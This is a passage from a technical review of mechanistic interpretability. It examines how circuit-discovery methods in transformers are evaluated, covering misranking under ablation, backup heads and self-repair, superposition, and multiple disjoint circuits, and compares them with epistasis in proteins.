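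In MIB's IOI test, for example, the corrupted sentences replace only the second mention of the giver with a new name, so in the sentence about Mary and John, Bob gives the apple. Patching detects only signals that differ between the two sentences, and everything before the new name is identical. A circuit's score therefore doesn't drop if it leaves out the components that process the names in the first clause. MIB uses the same sentence pairs for every method, so the scores are comparable, but the circuits may still be incomplete.

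In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, published the same year, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed statistical tests for three criteria of a good circuit. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of six circuits from the literature, those that researchers had built into a network came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Such tests are useful for judging one proposed circuit, but a search algorithm has to choose among many, so its score must at least rank the better of two circuits higher.

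### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They suspected that ablation distorts the comparison. A component inside the circuit normally receives signals from the whole network, but during the test many of its inputs hold replacement values, so it computes something it would not compute in the intact model. They call this context distortion. If the replacement values disrupt one circuit less than another, the first can score higher without being a better account of the model.

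The study compared only circuits of equal size and measured each in two ways. Faithfulness was measured by the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the model on 100 prompts, with lower divergence counting as more faithful. Agreement was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including wrong answers. For the greater-than task, the study instead counted how often the predicted year was later than the starting year. Agreement was always measured using resampling, with values from three other prompts in turn. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with lower agreement had higher faithfulness.

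Some misranking would occur even without context distortion, because divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008 but chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.49 but chooses the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider the size of the loss in agreement more important.

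In one experiment, they edited existing circuits instead of using a discovery method. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks and the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench models, then swapped some of the components or edges for others from outside the circuit. The number of swaps ranged from one to 75% of the circuit. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

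Other ablations misranked circuits much more often than resampling did. On the greater-than task, resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the higher-scoring circuit had on average 26 points less agreement than the other. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation scored the edited circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, although those edited circuits were on average 61 points worse. Resampling did this in about 1% of comparisons on the same task, and the edited circuits were then only negligibly worse.

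These results favour resampling, but the comparison isn't neutral. Agreement was also measured with resampling, so a faithfulness score based on zeroing was judged against a different intervention. Gupta and colleagues also trained the InterpBench models with swapped activations, so resampling is the only ablation those networks were trained for.

### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. For the four language-model tasks, the next table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked, with the average loss of agreement in percentage points in brackets. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges.

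| Method | Resampling | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ in agreement, so the score is informative but far from reliable. The overall rate was similar with KL divergence (18.0%), the logit difference (16.4%) and a difference of probabilities (17.6%).

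Although misranking was frequent, the losses were usually small. Half of the misranked pairs under resampling differed by 0.67 points or less, or two answers out of 300. With only 100 prompts, a new sample could easily reverse the ranking of two such circuits. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs (0.7% of all pairs compared) differed by 5 points or more, and the share was about the same in the experiment with edited circuits.

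EAP-IG's rate is high partly because most pairs contained two good circuits that performed almost equally well. On IOI, its circuits agreed with the model on 98% of prompts on average, compared with 90% for EAP's, and on the greater-than task they produced a valid year 99.7% of the time. In the ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG averaged at least 99.7% on every task, while EAP fell to 26% on one. Geng and colleagues' agreement scores support the view that EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP at a given size, even though faithfulness ranks EAP-IG's circuits less reliably than EAP's.

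The same measurements show how much a published circuit can leave out. The hand-made circuit for completing Python documentation has 24 edges and gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts. Circuits of the same size found automatically by ACDC and Edge-SP did little better, averaging 36% and 37%, so 24 edges may be too few for this task.

### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in agreement by at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. They grouped the ablated edges by the component that receives them and restored a random 80% of the groups, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten attempts at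 each level. An attempt counted only if it corrected the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the other set.

At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. The same restoration also worked on new prompts, so the correction didn't depend only on the prompts used to find it. Replacement signals, even when taken from real text, can therefore determine which circuit scores higher.

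The figure of 96 doesn't mean that context distortion explains 96% of misranking, because Geng and colleagues chose pairs that were persistently misranked and allowed up to 50 attempts for each. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, but the calculation shows how generous the criterion is. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A control with correctly ranked pairs would help, because if restoring random signals reversed those rankings just as often, the corrections would show only that rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues also point out that restored signals can supply information the circuit could not compute by itself, and that a circuit can agree with the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

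Restoring about 5% of the groups was often enough to correct the ranking. This happened in 60 cases, and the typical restoration was 17 edges into a single component. Geng and colleagues suggest that such inputs may carry information about the task, or may only keep the component operating in its normal range. If they carry information that the task needs, a circuit without them has incomplete recall. If they only keep the component in its normal range, adding their sources to the circuit would make it more faithful but less precise. The restoration experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the ranking improves in both.

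## How does dense interconnection change the problem compared with protein residues?

The effect of removing one part of a network depends on what the other parts are doing, which is why restoring a few signals could reverse the ranking of two circuits. Residues in a protein also depend on one another, so comparing the two problems requires knowing how many interactions each has, how strong they are, and whether anything predicts where they occur.

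### Epistasis and allostery

When the effect of one mutation depends on which other mutations a protein carries, biologists call this epistasis. They measure it with a double mutant cycle, which compares the effect of two mutations together with the sum of their separate effects:

ε = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

If ε is 0, the effects add up. *Massively parallel genetic perturbation suggests the energetic structure of an amyloid-β transition state* applied the method to a 42-residue peptide, measuring 42,954 variants with up to eight mutations each. The typical pair of mutations occurred in about a thousand variants. Such experiments can reveal structure because mutations at residues that don't touch usually have additive effects on energy, while residues in contact are often coupled.

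How well the effects of single mutations predict their combined effect depends on which mutations are combined. *Identification of stabilizing point mutations through mutagenesis of destabilized protein libraries* reports melting temperatures for CcdB, a bacterial toxin, with two or three stabilising mutations more than 7 ångströms apart. The sum of the single effects correlated with the measured change at r = 0.98, accounting for about 96% of the variance. This figure applies only to residues chosen to be far apart. In combinations of more than seven mutations, the effects no longer added up. However, the researchers had dropped the distance rule for these larger combinations, and one of them had changes at positions 8, 10, 11 and 12, so crowding may explain the failure as well as the number of mutations does.

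*The genetic architecture of protein stability* (Faure et al., 2024) combined tens of mutations at once. Adding up the energy of each mutation predicted the stability of the fold very well, and including pairwise couplings improved the prediction. With 34 mutations, each present or absent, about 17 billion variants are possible. The additive model needs 34 energy terms to cover them, and the pairwise model needs 596, which matches 34 single terms, 561 pairs and a constant. The couplings were strongest between residues in contact and became weaker with distance along the chain.

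These models add up energies, and additive energies can still produce strong epistasis in a protein's function. Suppose a protein's folded state is 3 kcal/mol more stable than its unfolded state, so that 99% of the molecules are folded at room temperature. A mutation that reduces this stability by 2 kcal/mol lowers the folded share to 84%, and two such mutations lower it to 16%. Each mutation alone lowers the share by about 15 percentage points, but together they lower it by about 84, nearly three times the sum. A scan of single mutations would understate the importance of both residues, because the protein stays mostly folded after either mutation alone.

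Residues can also act at a distance through allostery, in which a change in one part of a protein alters a site elsewhere. The lac repressor, in which Grad-CAM ranked a stabilising sheet highest, is a textbook example. When a sugar made from lactose binds in the protein's core, the protein changes shape and its separate DNA-binding part binds DNA less tightly. The core residues that transmit this change matter to the function, but a list of DNA-binding residues leaves them out.

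Circuits usually include components that contribute indirectly. The IOI circuit, for example, includes the heads that detect the repeated name, several steps before the output. The equivalent in a protein would be the functional site plus every residue that influences it, which is more than databases of binding and catalytic sites record. Comparing precision between the two fields therefore means comparing a narrow target in proteins with a broad one in networks.

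### How many others can one component reach?

However long a protein chain is, only a limited number of residues can fit within 10 ångströms of any one residue and count as its contacts. A protein twice as long therefore has roughly twice as many contacts.

A transformer has no such limit, because whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays available to all later layers. In the graph from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a component that computes f(a + b) therefore has one edge from a and another from b.

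GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and 11,611 if each head counts as a single receiver. By the second count, about 94% of all pairs of nodes have an edge. The 144 heads, 12 MLPs, input and output make 158 nodes, which form 158 · 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. The only pairs without a direct connection are heads in the same layer. There are 66 such pairs in each of the 12 layers, or 792 in all, which leaves 12,403 − 792 = 11,611 edges. Doubling the depth to 24 such layers would give 47,557 edges, about four times as many.

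An edge in this graph means that one component could influence another, but the receiver may not use the sender's output. The IOI circuit found by hand contains about 3% of the edges. Dense wiring increases the number of candidate edges a method has to reject, but it doesn't imply that most of them matter.

The wiring is also little help in choosing among the candidates. The residues of a functional site are often scattered along the chain but close together in the folded protein, so BioBlobs could search for clusters of neighbouring residues. The heads of the IOI circuit, by contrast, lie in different layers because later heads use the output of earlier ones, and a head's position in the graph is weak evidence of whether it belongs to the circuit.

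### Removing and restoring two heads

Two heads can interact even without an edge between them if a later component uses both. Suppose the score is 1 when the model does its task and 0 when it fails. There are then two extreme cases.

| | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both heads working | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only one working | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither working | 0 | 0 |
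| Fall when one head is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Rise when one head is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Fall when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| ε | 1 | −1 |

These are the OR arrangement, which removing one head at a time misses, and the AND arrangement, which restoring one at a time misses. The last row applies the double mutant cycle to heads, using the fall in the score as the effect. The resulting value has a different sign in each arrangement, and would be 0 if the two heads' contributions added up.

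Chen and colleagues looked for both arrangements in GPT-2 small. They searched for IOI circuits by noising and by denoising, keeping the two circuits about equal in size. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did very little damage.

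Part of this agreement is automatic, because noising misses an edge precisely when removing it has little effect. The heads' known roles provide better evidence. OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the hand-made IOI circuit, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. It is unclear how common each arrangement is. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, but a method that learns a mask found many more ADDER edges, so the proportions depend on the search method as well as the model.

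Testing all pairs would avoid the choice between removal and restoration. This is feasible for the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, which form 12,090 pairs, but its 32,491 edges form about 528 million. Even if every pair were tested, a function with three interchangeable parts would survive the removal of any two.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of such redundancy is the set of backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit in 2022. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these heads compensate. On the paper's sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

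The backups' contribution could rise without sustaining the behaviour, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. Their response therefore made up for 0.57, or two thirds, of the loss.

Compensation also occurs outside this circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues replaced layer outputs in the language model Chinchilla 7B with values from other inputs of the same task, and other layers made up for much of the loss. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The 70% estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from this work.

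Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair more systematically in 2024 and found two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, normalisation enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. The other involves neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and do less when that output is missing. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Normalisation seems to play only a small part in the IOI case. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its normal values, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

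### Finding a backup by removing the original

Tests on the intact model may be unable to find a backup component that does nothing while the original works. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score built from these quantities can distinguish the two, however good the estimate.

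Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. It ranks heads by

growth = effect with the primary heads removed − effect in the intact model

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output when the head is ablated. A head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.20 has a growth of 0.19. A head with an effect of 0.30 both times has a growth of 0, even though it matters more.

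With the three name movers as the primary set, CoAx ranked the eight backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941 and an average precision of 0.557. The best method that used only the intact model had an AUROC of 0.665 and an average precision of 0.098, and random scores would have an average precision of about 0.06. When Gong and colleagues instead removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so similar damage alone isn't enough for CoAx to find the backups.

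The comparison is somewhat circular, because these eight heads were classed as backups after earlier researchers saw them respond when the name movers were gone, and CoAx measures something very similar. A score closer to the original criterion does even better, with an AUROC of 0.971. Gong and colleagues also ran a more independent test on 12 cases from four mechanisms. For each head, they measured how much repair disappeared when they held the head at its normal output, and compared this with the head's growth on separate prompts. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20, so growth carries some information about repair in general, but much less than the IOI result suggests. The researcher also has to know the primary heads already.

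### Does a backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "backup" components respond to the original component all along, not only when it fails, as the name suggests, and that ablation only makes the response visible.

They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. Each model had one or two "core" neurons whose signal was so important that swapping it with the value from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later unit to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

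E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes +4. On the linear account, the unit follows the same rule at every dose, though someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would think its role had changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

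Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, though a gentle curve could fit the five doses about as well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. The researchers selected the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

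The dose scale shows why ordinary ablation can mislead. Suppose a core neuron has the value 2 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. Replacing the neuron's output with the halfway value, 4, removes the difference. Replacing it with 0 on the true statement gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal the researcher meant to remove.

The two studies of IOI disagree less than their wording suggests. Gong and colleagues found that the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and that their response grew as more name movers were removed. Both findings fit a line with a negative slope, which doesn't have to start at a negative contribution. The practical disagreement is over whether a researcher can find such heads without first breaking the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes with the direction that each later unit reads. Closer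 matches tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. If this holds on other tasks, matching weights could indicate likely interactions in networks, as physical contact does in proteins. But the match doesn't give the sign of the slope, and it predicts a unit's ordinary effect about as well as it predicts steepness.

### Which heads can replace which?

Self-repair shows what a network does after damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, asked what replacements are possible. They removed one head, multiplied the output of another head in the same layer by whatever factor worked best, and calculated the share of the damage that this undid:

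S(i→j) = 1 − (damage with head j rescaled) / (damage from removing head i)

If removing head i changes the output by 0.010 and rescaling head j reduces the change to 0.004, S is 0.6. The experimenter chooses the scaling factor for each input, so a high S doesn't mean that the network would make the replacement by itself.

In an image model, the best replacement for a head depended heavily on the image. The same head remained the best replacement 83% of the time after a mild change of colour, but only 17% of the time between different images, which is no better than the 20% expected from a random choice among five candidates. A fixed list of primary and backup heads would therefore describe such a model poorly. Heads with similar weights, attention patterns or outputs were not better replacements, since the correlations between these similarities and S were all below 0.02.

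Larger models had better replacements available. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best replacement undid 27% of the damage on average at 1.5 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. Part of such a rise can come from having more heads to choose from, but in Qwen the figure still rose from 16% to 27% with only two candidates per head. In the image models, the two-candidate figures didn't rise steadily. Chen, Li and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch and found that widening them raised the best-replacement figure from 19% to 25%, while going from 12 to 18 layers left it at about 21%. Redundancy depends on how a model grows, and results from GPT-2 small may understate it in some larger models.

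These are replacements for one head at a time, and two removed heads may need the same substitute. In the 12-head last layer of an image model, the researchers tested every possible subset of three, six or nine heads. With the best six for each image, the model gave its original answer on 99.6% of 448 images, even though half the layer's heads had been removed.

### One neuron, several functions

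Redundancy gives one function several possible carriers. Superposition does the reverse, so that one neuron can take part in many functions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple model in which a layer's activity is a sum of directions, one for each feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, such as "written in French", and wᵢ is its direction. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up part of another.

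Two neurons can store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, reading along its direction gives 1. When only feature 2 is active, the same reading gives −0.5, and a later neuron that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When both are active, the reading for feature 1 is 0.5, half its true value. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

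Ablating the first neuron in this example disturbs all three features. A method that selects it for feature 1 is correct, even though the neuron is shared with the other two. Precision and recall count each unit as inside or outside a function, so they can't capture this sharing. A method that needs both neurons to cover feature 2 will also select everything that stores features 1 and 3.

A neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition. Two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both activate the first neuron, but the directions are at right angles, so the features can be separated exactly. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, but no rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions.

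Residues, like neurons, can have several roles, such as binding a molecule and helping to hold the fold together. But a residue is a physical unit fixed by chemistry, and experimenters can usually define a binding site by which residues touch the partner molecule. In a network with superposition, the neuron may be the wrong unit of analysis.

### Differences of kind and degree

Proteins and neural networks differ only in degree in how their parts interact. Mutations and ablations can both have joint effects far from the sum of their separate effects, and both proteins and networks can have reserves that hide the loss of a single part. The number of possible direct connections also differs only in degree, although it grows with the square of a transformer's depth and roughly in proportion to a protein's length. The evidence doesn't support a numerical ranking of interaction strength, because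 the 96% for CcdB comes from well-separated mutations that affect stability, while the IOI experiments concern heads selected for compensating for one another.

Superposition makes the problem different in kind when the units are neurons, because there may be no way to assign features to separate neurons. Another difference in kind is that networks have no physical space in which units can touch. Contact between residues helps to predict which mutations will interact, and biologists can observe it without changing the protein or training a model. In a transformer, the order of the layers matters, but heads within a layer can be renumbered without changing what the model computes, so no two of them are neighbours in any sense.

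The most serious difference may be that biologists have more independent evidence, from protein structures, mutation scans and evolution. When they line up related proteins position by position, the residues that have changed least are often the ones that matter to function. Separately trained networks are only a partial substitute, because similar roles can recur in them but not at matching positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite studies that found consistent IOI circuits in Pythia language models of different sizes, and heads with the same role in different model families. But the core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found were in layer 18 of Llama and layers 28 and 33 of Gemma. Researchers therefore have to match parts by comparing their behaviour or weights, often with the same ablation and patching experiments they wanted to check.

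Networks are still much easier to experiment on than proteins. Testing every substitution in a protein with 330 residues, each with 19 possible substitutions, would require 6,270 single mutants, and testing every pair would require nearly 20 million double mutants. Training networks with few connections could also reduce the number of candidates, but it would not provide a separate record of which ones carry out the function.

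## Is there one correct location to find?

Precision and recall compare the units a method selects with F, the set of units that carry out the function, so they assume that there is only one such set. But a neural network may contain several different sets of edges that are each enough to perform a task. A method can then score badly just because it found a different set from the one in the reference.

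A small network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

c = max(0, x + y)

d = max(0, x + y − 1)

The network answers yes if a + b + c − 2d is above 0.5. Units a and b alone give the right answer for all four possible inputs, because one of them is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Units c and d alone do too, because c counts the ones and d cancels the count when there are two. If the reference circuit is {a, b}, a method that returns {c, d} has zero precision and zero recall, even though it found a working half of the network.

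In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the results, many circuits made no errors, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. Language models are far too large for an exhaustive list, so researchers have to search for alternatives.

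### Searching for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for "sheaves", circuits that still perform the task when every other edge carries zero. Most circuit tests are milder because the edges outside the circuit carry values from another input, which still contain much of the original information.

Their search builds on DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues that learns a mask over the edges, much as edge pruning does. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping the edge. After finding a first sheaf R, Chen and colleagues search again with a penalty on overlap:

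overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R

loss = task error + λₛ · size + λ_c · incompleteness + λₒ · overlap(R)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network. The size term has the same form as the overlap term but covers every edge. Keeping an edge outside R adds a penalty of λₛ/|E|, while keeping one from R adds (λₛ + λₒ)/|E|, so the search reuses an edge from R only if its benefit outweighs the extra λₒ/|E|.

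For IOI, the search produced these two sheaves:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the sheaf | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges found in either one. If sheaf A were the reference circuit, sheaf B would have a precision of 7.4% and a recall of 8.3%, although both perform the task perfectly.

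The overlap is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The penalty made a large difference, since two runs that differed only in their random starting points shared 18.5% of their union. On other tasks, testing grammatical agreement or Python documentation, pairs found with the penalty shared 5.1% to 11.0%, and every sheaf had an accuracy above 91%.

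The sheaves differ much less in their components, which overlap by 64.2%. But each sheaf uses about 70% of all components, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

### Do the two sheaves work independently?

Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, both sheaves are active in the intact model and each supports the task independently. That is true of the small network above, where c and d still give the right answers after a and b are removed.

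In GPT-2, by contrast, removing sheaf A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet the model does no better than guessing. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the sheaves have an essential part in common, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case it isn't a mechanism that the model uses in normal operation.

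The second possibility is an objection to any method that optimises a mask. The search adjusts about 32,000 numbers until the remaining network scores one name above another. It may assemble a working sheaf from parts that serve other purposes in the intact model, or whose effects normally cancel out. Setting all other edges to zero distorts the context, which makes this more likely. Running the same search on a network that can't do the task would be a useful control, since any working sheaf found there would be a product of the search.

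The best reply to this objection is that methods that don't train a mask also return different circuits. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer, only 174 of the 608 edges found across all runs appeared in every IOI circuit. The average circuit had 353 edges, so about half of each one recurred in every run. EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the sentences changed. Mask training is therefore not the only cause of the variation, although ACDC's circuits overlapped far more than the sheaves did.

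How much the circuits found by edge pruning overlapped depended on what they had to reproduce. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their union when the training rewarded only the right answer, while the least similar pair shared 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater agreement to edges that preserve the overall output and aren't specific to the task. The difference also fits a simpler explanation, that a loosely specified function can be carried out in more ways.

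### Three edges in common

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search and found twenty IOI sheaves, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the sheaves contain 7,382 distinct edges, but only 11 are in all twenty. Without the penalty, the sheaves contained 6,560 distinct edges, with 20 common to all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the sheaves don't converge on a common core.

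The 11 edges shared by all twenty sheaves could also be a common core. The number of shared edges cannot rise as sheaves are added, and twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 edges also reach an accuracy of over 90% by themselves. An exhaustive search within them found three edges that reach 86.7% alone. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output.

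Surprisingly, three edges can do a task that seemed to need 26 heads, plausibly by counting names. Nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so it should attend equally to every token. In the hand-made IOI circuit, this head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The giver's name occurs twice in the sentence and the other name once, so the giver's name would have its score lowered more, leaving the right name with the higher score. If so, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut that differs from the head's behaviour in the intact model, where it attends selectively and works against the right answer.

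On the usual IOI task, the three edges are hard to replace. Deleting them from the twenty sheaves lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no sheaf with accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that no edge is indispensable, and give two reasons.

The first comes from removing edges from the full model. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a single chain, so cutting any one should stop the signal. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

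The second reason is that when Chen and colleagues split the task by word order, the search found sparse, accurate circuits for each half without any of the three edges. The right answer is the first name mentioned in one half of the sentences, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and the second name in the other half. But each half is easier than the whole task. A circuit that always copies the first name would solve one half without detecting that a name is repeated, so the result doesn't show that the three edges are replaceable when both orders occur.

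### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a large network should contain many different circuits for a task. Their argument assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's outputs and that these contributions add up. The number of possible circuits is enormous, so some must have nearly the same total.

For example, GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges can form more than 10^1,900 circuits of 1,000 edges. Recording the logits of both names in each of 100 sentences gives 200 values. Even if we divide the range of each value into a million intervals, there are only 10^1,200 combinations, so many circuits must fall into the same combination and produce almost identical logits. Chen and colleagues show that, under a further counting condition, two such circuits can have little overlap.

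But the counting shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and two useless circuits can also have nearly identical outputs. To conclude that both circuits are faithful, Chen and colleagues also assume that each one's logits differ from the full model's by less than half of the right answer's lead. If the right answer leads by 3 and no logit moves by more than 1, the lead is still at least 1, so the answer stays the same. This step is sound, but it assumes the closeness to the model that a proof of faithfulness would have to establish.

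The argument also leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that the effects of edges are additive with a small error. Additivity is a strong assumption for sheaves, which remove about 97% of the network's edges, and the evidence on backup heads shows that effects in the IOI circuit aren't additive. The theorem makes it plausible that a large network has several faithful circuits with little overlap, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has them.

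### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, each time with newly sampled words, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

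In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 37% of their union on average, and two from the same band shared 38%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the extraction with new words, and very little from word frequency. The variation hardly affected performance. Circuits tested on data from another run in the same band kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy, depending on the model.

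Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether some edges specialise in rare or common words. They started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73.3 points in the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by about 1 point. Edges that appear specific to one frequency band therefore help with copying in general. The researchers also tested this more directly by inserting the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In all models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

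The edges shared by all five conditions do not form a complete circuit. On their own, they kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Using the edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits have a common core, but finding it requires including edges that are missing from some of them.

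A looser test would have hidden this difference. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Under that rule, the accuracy of the strict core rose by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where it had been about 12%. A study that uses this rule can therefore report a short list of edges with a high accuracy that depends mostly on edges outside the list.

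To check that their tests would detect specialisation if it existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Under one rule the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and gives a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and in these models the tests detected a difference in both structure and function. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

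These results weaken the inference that different edges mean different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues show that their sheaves have different edges and similar accuracy, but they don't show that the sheaves compute the answer differently.

### When no replacement turns up

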